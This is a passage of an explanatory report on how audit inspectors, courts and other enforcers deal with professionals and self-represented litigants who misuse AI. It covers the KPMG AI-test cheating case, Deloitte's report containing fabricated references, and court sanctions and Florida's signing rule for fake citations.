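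American auditors have less guidance on AI. According to CalCPA, California's society of accountants, the PCAOB's amendments on technology-assisted analysis don't specifically cover AI, so firms assume that the older standards permit it if they validate the tools. The accounting firm Grant Thornton has asked the board for clear guidance. The board's plans for 2026 included a research project on whether it needs to act on auditors' growing use of technology, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026).

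### What inspectors have found

The most useful finding so far concerns how firms manage their tools. The FRC's *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms approve software for audits. These tools can have wide effects. KPMG's transaction scoring, for example, scans millions of entries for anomalies, according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025).

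All six firms tested such tools before releasing them, but none formally measured how they affected audit quality. Firms that counted users did so mainly to manage software licences. Only two stated a tool's limitations in their approval documents. Firms generally didn't monitor whether teams used only approved tools, and relied instead on measures such as blocking unauthorised downloads. Blocking downloads wouldn't stop an auditor from typing a client's figures into a chatbot on a phone. The firms supplied most of this information in 2024, so their practices may have improved since.

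The FRC found weaknesses in how firms monitor their software. A complaint would probably never have revealed them, because clients and investors can't see that monitoring. This is the best evidence that inspection can find problems that complaints miss, but weak monitoring doesn't show that an auditor misused AI.

The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that the regulator's March guidance was "not a response to identified quality deficiencies". Auditors may be using AI carefully, but inspectors may also have seen little of it, because inspections lag well behind practice. The FRC's *Key findings and good practice* (2025), published that October, covers audits for financial years ending between June 2022 and May 2024. In 2024 the six firms were still using generative AI only for chatbots and similar aids. At the same pace,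 an audit of a company's 2026 accounts wouldn't appear in such a report until about May 2028.

Inspectors also tend to classify mistakes by their place in the accounts. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) lists recurring problems in areas such as revenue, provisions and inventory. If an AI tool misread a sales contract and the auditor didn't notice, the inspector might record weak evidence on revenue. According to CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026), the FRC judged that 79% of the 116 audits it inspected needed no more than limited improvements. That figure doesn't indicate whether AI contributed to the faults in the others.

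The chance of finding AI errors also depends on how many audits inspectors examine. In its 2025 round, the PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each of the "Big Four" firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). If 2% of a firm's audits contained a serious AI error, and inspectors chose audits at random and caught every error in them, they would have a 73% chance of finding at least one. If they caught only one error in four, the chance would fall to 27%. Inspectors who pick riskier audits will do better, but they read only parts of each audit, which makes errors easier to miss.

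### An American inspector under pressure

The PCAOB has weakened since 2025. The House of Representatives voted that year to abolish it, but the Senate dropped the proposal. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, then replaced all but one of its members, cut its budget and ordered staff reductions, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). For 2025, Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counted 28 enforcement actions over audits before the board's chair left and five afterwards.

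Flook (2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5% in 2025. The firm attributes the drop to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including wider use of AI.

The CLS Blue Sky Blog post is sceptical of the Big Four's latest improvement. It puts the odds of the improvement happening by chance at one in 14,000, and calculates that earlier trends would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. The board also approved the four reports on dates spread over nine weeks, whereas a year earlier it dated them all the same day. The author suspects that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

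Other figures give the doubts some support. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that regulators around the world had findings in 35% of inspected audits in their 2025 survey, slightly more than in the previous one. These regulators apply different standards, so the comparison is rough. EY may be right that AI is improving audits, but if the sceptics are right, a clean inspection report is weak evidence of how well an auditor used AI.

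The PCAOB also intends to focus its inspections more on firms' quality control systems, according to one of its members in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*. The FRC is making a similar change. Examining these systems should help inspectors find firms that let staff use untested tools, but someone reading the file is more likely to catch an individual auditor who ignores a good policy.

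### The KPMG partner who cheated on an AI test

The best-known case of AI misuse by an auditor involved a training test, not an audit, and the auditor's own firm imposed the fine. In July 2025, a KPMG Australia partner taking a mandatory course on using AI uploaded the course material to an AI platform to help answer a question. The firm's detection software caught this in August, according to Accounting Times' *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine* (2026). The partner had to retake the test and pay A$10,000, as The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) reported in February.

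HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* adds that the fine will come out of the partner's future income and that the firm found 28 such cases that financial year, using monitoring tools introduced in 2024. The partner is a registered company auditor, so a licensing body could also take action. One trade newsletter expected Chartered Accountants ANZ, the institute for Australia and New Zealand, to impose further sanctions, but none has become widely known.

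Regulators have punished cheating on internal tests without needing a rule on AI. In September 2021 the PCAOB fined KPMG Australia $450,000 because its auditors had cheated on such tests (Ho, 2021, *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors*). But the firm had discovered in early 2020 that staff were sharing answers, and had reported itself (KPMG Australia, 2021).

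In both cases, the firm caught the cheating. An inspector checking training records will normally see only that everyone passed. Senator Barbara Pocock criticised the self-reporting rules after the 2026 case, according to Outlook Business' *KPMG Australia Partner Fined $7,000 for Using AI to Cheat in Training*. Her concern is reasonable, because a firm with poor monitoring would have nothing to report and might look more honest than KPMG.

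### Deloitte's refund

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report it had paid Deloitte Australia A$440,000 to produce. According to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025), the report contained three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed errors and alerted the media (Newsday, 2025).

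In early October, the department published a corrected version that removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. In it, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI system. The firm agreed to refund part of its fee but maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. The following month, Fortune (2025) reported that another Deloitte report, a million-dollar one for a Canadian government, contained fabricated research.

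Audit inspectors had no reason to read Deloitte's report because it was policy advice, not an audit, even though they supervise Deloitte's audits of companies. Anyone may sell policy advice without a licence. If Ms Moran had put the invented quotation in a legal brief, the judge could have referred her to the bar. The Australian government got a partial refund as a customer.

A professional institute might still have been able to act against individual accountants, because the international ethics code covers all their professional work, including consultancy. But a consultancy team may consist of economists, lawyers and software specialists, and an accounting institute can't discipline non-members. No licensing body is widely known to have acted over either report.

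Requiring a licence for policy advice would be drastic, since it would also cover academics and charities that write for governments. Clients can protect themselves more simply with contracts that require disclosure of AI use, checked references and a refund for faulty work. Audit regulators could also treat a badly checked consultancy report as a reason to inspect the same firm's audits more closely. That would make sense only if the two sides share tools or managers, because a weak consultancy team doesn't prove that the auditors are careless.

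### Could other boards copy inspection?

So far, inspections have not publicly uncovered more AI misuse than complaints have. Courts have flagged hundreds of American lawyers for misusing AI, and the UK's General Medical Council had received 14 complaints about doctors' use of AI by mid-2026. No audit regulator is widely known to have penalised anyone for misusing AI in an audit. But there is too little evidence to show that auditors are more careful than lawyers or doctors. Most published inspections predate the wider use of generative AI in audits, and American law keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problem within a year.

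Engineering boards could copy the method most easily, because their licence holders should already keep calculations and records of their decisions. An inspector who opened Mr Reyes's file could ask where each load came from and might notice the missing roof. The obstacle is cost. North Carolina licenses about 34,000 engineers, so inspecting one project a year from 1% of them would mean 340 inspections, roughly twice the number of cases its board had in 2025.

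Confidentiality makes it harder to inspect lawyers' files, but not impossible. New Jersey already audits lawyers' client bank accounts at random. In a similar inspection, a regulator could ask a firm which AI tools it uses, whether it puts client data into them and how it checks the results, without opening every client's file. Regulators could also run a citation checker on a random sample of public court filings.

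Inspection would be hardest in medicine, because inspectors could check notes only if clinics kept recordings or AI scribes' first drafts, and keeping those creates privacy risks.

Boards that can't afford inspectors could copy the peer review that most state accountancy boards require. The reviewed firm pays for it, so it costs the board little. But the firm also chooses its reviewer, who may be lenient in the hope of getting the same treatment, so a board would have to check some of the reviews itself.

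## Who polices people without a licence?

Inspection and peer review reach only people who hold a licence or work for a firm that needs one. But most people American courts have caught filing AI fabrications were representing themselves and had no licence. Suppose Ms Moran's client asks a free chatbot to draft a motion to revive the claim he lost because of her brief, and the motion cites two cases that don't exist. No licensing body can discipline him, so the judge has to deal with it.

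### How big the gap is

The best measure comes from Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions. In October 2025 Pfefferkorn found 160 American cases in it that involved self-represented litigants (58%) and 114 that involved lawyers. UNC Law Library put the self-represented share at about 60% of 1,058 cases in June 2026, and Vaquill's count from October 2026 also gives 60%. The share stayed nearly constant over that year while the number of cases grew more than fivefold.

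Britain looks similar. Lee provisionally put 64% of his 100 British entries in the self-represented group, which includes lawyers acting for themselves, and 18% in the group for lawyers. The rest were mixed or unclear.

Self-represented people file only about a third of federal civil cases and appeals, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. They may rely on AI more than lawyers do, or check it less. Their errors may also be caught more often, because many of their opponents have lawyers who will look up every citation.

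No comparable figure for AI harm in general is widely known. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, gathered 9,705 entries from three public databases of AI incidents. They classified 6,893 of them by how companies and authorities responded, for example with a lawsuit or a denial, but not by whether the person using the AI held a licence. The share of AI harm that involves a licensed professional at work is probably well below the 40% or so in court filings, because the databases also cover deepfakes and faulty products that involve no profession.

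Researchers could estimate the share of entries that involve a licence holder doing licensed work by checking 300 entries at random. The estimate would be accurate to within about six percentage points. But each entry rests on a media article, so the result would reflect what journalists chose to report, and they probably write more often about a lawyer who cites a fake case than about a tenant who does. The OECD's incident monitor also counts invented citations as an AI incident partly because they break professional standards (OECD, *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines*, 2025).

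### What a judge can do

When Moran's client signs his motion, he takes on much the same duty as Moran did, because Rule 11 covers everyone who signs a filing in a federal civil case. In October 2025 a judge of the US Court of Federal Claims reminded a self-represented plaintiff that he had to check that the authorities he cited existed, according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI. In March 2026 a California appeal court ruled that the state's case law on fabricated citations also covers people without lawyers, as reported in California Attorney's Fees' *First District Court Of Appeal Publishes Opinion Informing In Pro Per Litigants*.

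The judge can't refer him to a bar or suspend him from practice, but has several other options:

- *Warn him.* Charlotin lists a Florida case in which a litigant received a second warning in July 2025 over one fabricated case.
- *Ignore or strike the filing.* An Alberta judge disregarded fabricated citations and ordered no costs, according to Charlotin.
- *Make him pay.* An Illinois man who cited nine nonexistent cases in an appeal had to pay more than $3,000, according to DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*.
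- *Restrict his filings.* A court can require a persistent litigant to get a judge's permission before filing anything new.
- *Dismiss the case.* In December 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a case containing several fake citations "with prejudice", Charlotin records, which means the plaintiff can't bring it again.

Judges penalise self-represented litigants for AI errors about as unevenly as they do lawyers. Mealey's *Pro Se AI Briefing Errors Met With Varying Outcomes* (2026) describes three state appeal courts that faced such errors. One dismissed the action, another awarded thousands of dollars in fees and the third only gave a warning. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's state judges dealt with at least 13 cases involving false material in the year to February 2026. In six of them, the material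 came from self-represented litigants, none of whom received a big fine.

Strom reported from the database that at least 24 self-represented litigants in the United States had received monetary sanctions by March 2026, more than half of them since December. The database already held 160 American cases involving such litigants the previous October, so if the count of sanctions was complete, judges had made fewer than 15% of these litigants pay. By October 2026, 27% of the American entries involving lawyers listed a sum of money.

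In the largest sanction at that point, a man who claims the rights to web addresses such as a.com was ordered to pay more than $66,000 in legal fees. His opponents had asked for more than $210,000. He had filed duplicate motions and kept citing fake cases after apologising for earlier ones. He appealed with a 456-page opening brief, which included at least two motions that the judge had already criticised for invented citations. Charlotin told Strom that many of the self-represented people who face sanctions are also vexatious litigants, so the fines may reflect their other conduct as much as their use of AI.

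Judges may also be able to find out how someone used a chatbot. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant couldn't keep his exchanges with Claude about his defence confidential, while a judge in Michigan protected a self-represented plaintiff's ChatGPT material (Bloomberg Law, *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, 2026). Until higher courts settle the point, Moran's client can't know whether the factory's lawyers will get to read what he typed.

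### Florida's rule for everyone who signs

Florida has gone furthest in putting lawyers and non-lawyers under one rule. On 28 May 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida (2026), in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, amended its rule on signing court documents. Since 15 June, every signer represents that the legal authorities in the document "exist and are accurately cited". If this is false, the judge must give the signer notice and a chance to be heard, and can then issue a reprimand, strike the document, order the signer to pay costs or legal fees, hold the signer in contempt or dismiss the case.

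The rule replaced varying local orders, several of which required people to disclose their use of AI. The court called those orders reasonable but wanted one approach across the state. It barred local courts from imposing such requirements, though they may still teach people about AI and warn them about sanctions.

Signers vouch for a document's general merits only "to the best of the signer's knowledge", but the new promise about authorities has no such qualification. If Moran's client filed his motion in Florida, he would break the rule even if he sincerely believed that both cases were real. His honesty could affect only the sanction. He would also make the promise just by signing, whether or not he had read the rule. A form that asked him to certify his citations might prompt him to check them. Judge Marc Treadwell, a federal judge in Georgia, takes that approach by ordering self-represented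 plaintiffs to disclose any use of AI and attest that their filings are accurate, according to DK Law.

It isn't clear whether a real case that doesn't support the point counts as "accurately cited". Texas has proposed clearer wording, under which signers would represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, according to Demir. Florida's rule took effect less than six months ago, and there are no widely known figures on its effects.

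### The argument for leniency

Moran's client turned to a chatbot because he couldn't pay a second lawyer. Bloomberg Law notes that the World Justice Project ranks the United States 112th of 143 countries for accessible and affordable civil justice. AI helps some people in his position. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen better pleadings from self-represented litigants, along with some that cite nonexistent cases.

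Moran's client will also struggle to check his citations. Liu and colleagues point out that commercial legal databases can charge up to $100 a search. CourtListener is free, but it doesn't hold every case. In their tests, searches for 132 genuine citations found nothing there, and an AI agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as fake. If the client searches CourtListener for a case and finds nothing, he can't tell whether the chatbot invented the case or the database lacks it.

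His questions may also make invented law more likely. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without legal training describe their problems ambiguously and start from mistaken beliefs, which a model may accept. If he asks which cases restart the deadline when a lawyer makes a mistake, he assumes that such cases exist, and the chatbot may invent some. The paper calls this effect plausible but doesn't measure it.

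American courts read self-represented people's filings generously, under a 1972 Supreme Court decision. The AI Incident Database's *Pro se litigants* page lists these litigants as a group affected by AI incidents. Its example is an Arizona man whom a court sanctioned for citations that a chatbot had apparently invented.

The argument from ignorance is strongest for first mistakes. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examines 12,842 federal complaints filed by self-represented plaintiffs. Complaints whose style suggested AI drafting came more often than the others from people with no earlier case in the sample, so serial litigants can't account for most of them. AI didn't seem to help these newcomers win. Among freely drafted complaints filed since ChatGPT's release, 61.1% of those that looked AI-written ended in dismissal, against 53.6% of the others, perhaps because AI encourages people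 to file weaker claims.

Ignorance is a poor excuse once a judge has pointed out the problem. In a Virginia case that Thomson Reuters describes, a defendant cited 42 nonexistent authorities. The judge offered a chance to fix the filing, but the defendant insisted that the court had wrongly assumed AI was responsible, and lost the motion. Judges also don't have to accept false law when they read someone's claim generously. Oscar Brownfield, an Oklahoma wrestling coach suing a school district, cited fictitious cases, and a magistrate judge fined him $500. His opponents had wanted $7,000. He asked a district judge to cancel the fine, arguing without success that precedent entitled people without lawyers to more leniency. According to Bloomberg Law, Brownfield had spent $1,800 on a course about hallucinations and ethical AI before the fine.

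### The burden on everyone else

An early federal order on fake citations, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, lists the harms as the opponent's wasted time and money, the court's wasted time, and damage to the legal system's reputation. These harms are the same whether or not the filer has a licence. In a family dispute, the opponent who pays a lawyer to look up nine fake cases may be no richer than the person who filed them.

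The volume of filings has also grown. Shah and Levy found that self-represented people's share of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, rose from a long-term average of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. By mid-2025, these cases generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Docket entries include motions, responses and orders. Minh Vu, who defends companies against disability claims, told Strom that some self-represented opponents answered her filings within an hour.

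Most of this burden doesn't come from fabrications, though. By Cohen-Sasson's figures, self-represented plaintiffs have filed about 25,700 federal civil cases a year since ChatGPT's release. In the year to October 2026, the database gained roughly 725 American entries involving self-represented people, including those from state courts, or fewer than three for every 100 federal cases. Many fakes go unnoticed, but even if courts missed four out of five fakes, most of these cases would contain none. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered".

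Stricter penalties for fake citations would do little to relieve crowded courts, since a person who files 20 accurate motions still takes up plenty of a judge's time. Shah and Levy don't claim that AI caused the increase, although they find it hard to explain any other way.

The burden argument is stronger on who should pay for looking up the fakes. If a judge only warns Moran's client, the factory bears that cost, but if the judge makes him pay all of it, he could owe thousands of dollars for trusting a product that millions of people use. A sensible compromise would be to strike the first faulty filing, let him correct it and order him to pay only if he files another. Dismissal for a first mistake would be harsher on him than a fine usually is on a lawyer, because he would lose his own claim.

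### Coaches, freelancers, office staff and fraudsters

People without a licence also misuse AI in professional work outside the courts. The table gives the main law and enforcer for four groups.

| Who | Example of misuse | Law that applies | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellness coach | Passes on a chatbot's treatment plan for depression | Practice act if the advice amounts to therapy or medicine, otherwise consumer law | Licensing boards and prosecutors, or the attorney general |
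| Freelancer | Sells a contract template that AI wrote and nobody checked | Contract and consumer law, and the practice act if the work needs a licence | The client in court, or the licensing authority |
| Office worker | Pastes customers' files into a public chatbot | Employment contract and privacy law | The employer and any privacy regulator |
| Fraudster | Poses as an engineer with AI-made plans | Criminal fraud and forgery law, and the practice act | Police and prosecutors, with boards passing on cases |

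A coach who gives poor advice about sleep but never claims to treat anyone probably falls outside the practice act, so a dissatisfied client can do little more than claim a refund. Office workers are easier to police because they have an employer. If the employer is a law firm, the lawyer who supervises them may also have to answer to the bar.

A case in England shows how far an employer can police AI misuse. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relays a Guardian report that a police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement, asking for one that would make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should "ever prepare a witness statement of any kind in this way", but it let the offender's four-year sentence stand. The officer left frontline duty without a professional regulator having to act. However, the misuse came to light only because a court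 examined the statement. An employer may never find out about a similar statement in an insurance claim or a school's disciplinary file.

### Comparing the remedies

Court rules like Florida's cover everyone who files, and a judge can apply them without another agency's help. But the judge can act only after a fake citation has reached the court, and the rules don't cover a coach's advice or a freelancer's contract. Fines also have little effect on people who can't pay them.

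Consumer and criminal law work well against people who deceive others, such as the fraudster, provided the police can find them. Prosecuting Moran's client for fraud would make no sense because he believed what the chatbot told him, but consumer law could apply to a company that promised him reliable legal research.

Requiring AI companies to warn users could alert people representing themselves in court to possible errors before they file. Pfefferkorn argues that companies shouldn't oversell their tools or hide their flaws, especially when selling them for legal research. A general notice that AI can make mistakes is easy to ignore, so a stronger duty would require the chatbot to look up each case and mark any it couldn't find. None of the general AI laws in force in Europe or the United States clearly requires this.

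Such checks would still make mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 raised the fewest false alarms, but about a quarter of its warnings were wrong and it missed over a third of the errors. If a chatbot marked too many genuine cases as doubtful, people might start ignoring its warnings.

Better public access to case law would make every other remedy more effective. In Canada, the law societies fund CanLII, a free database with generally complete coverage of court decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American judges can't fairly assume that checking is so easy, because free archives are incomplete and the federal courts' own system charges by the page. With a complete free archive, Moran's client could check his two cases in minutes, and a judge would have less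 reason to excuse him if he didn't.

Canada's experience also shows that free access to case law does not prevent every fabricated citation. The Alberta litigant who cited fabricated cases could have searched CanLII, and so could the Ontario lawyer who lost her licence for six months. No one knows whether fabrications are rarer in Canada than in the United States, because neither country counts the filings that people prepare with AI. Liu and colleagues therefore also want courts to explain the risks of AI in the guides they already give to people without lawyers. That would cost very little, and Florida's order expressly leaves courts free to do it.
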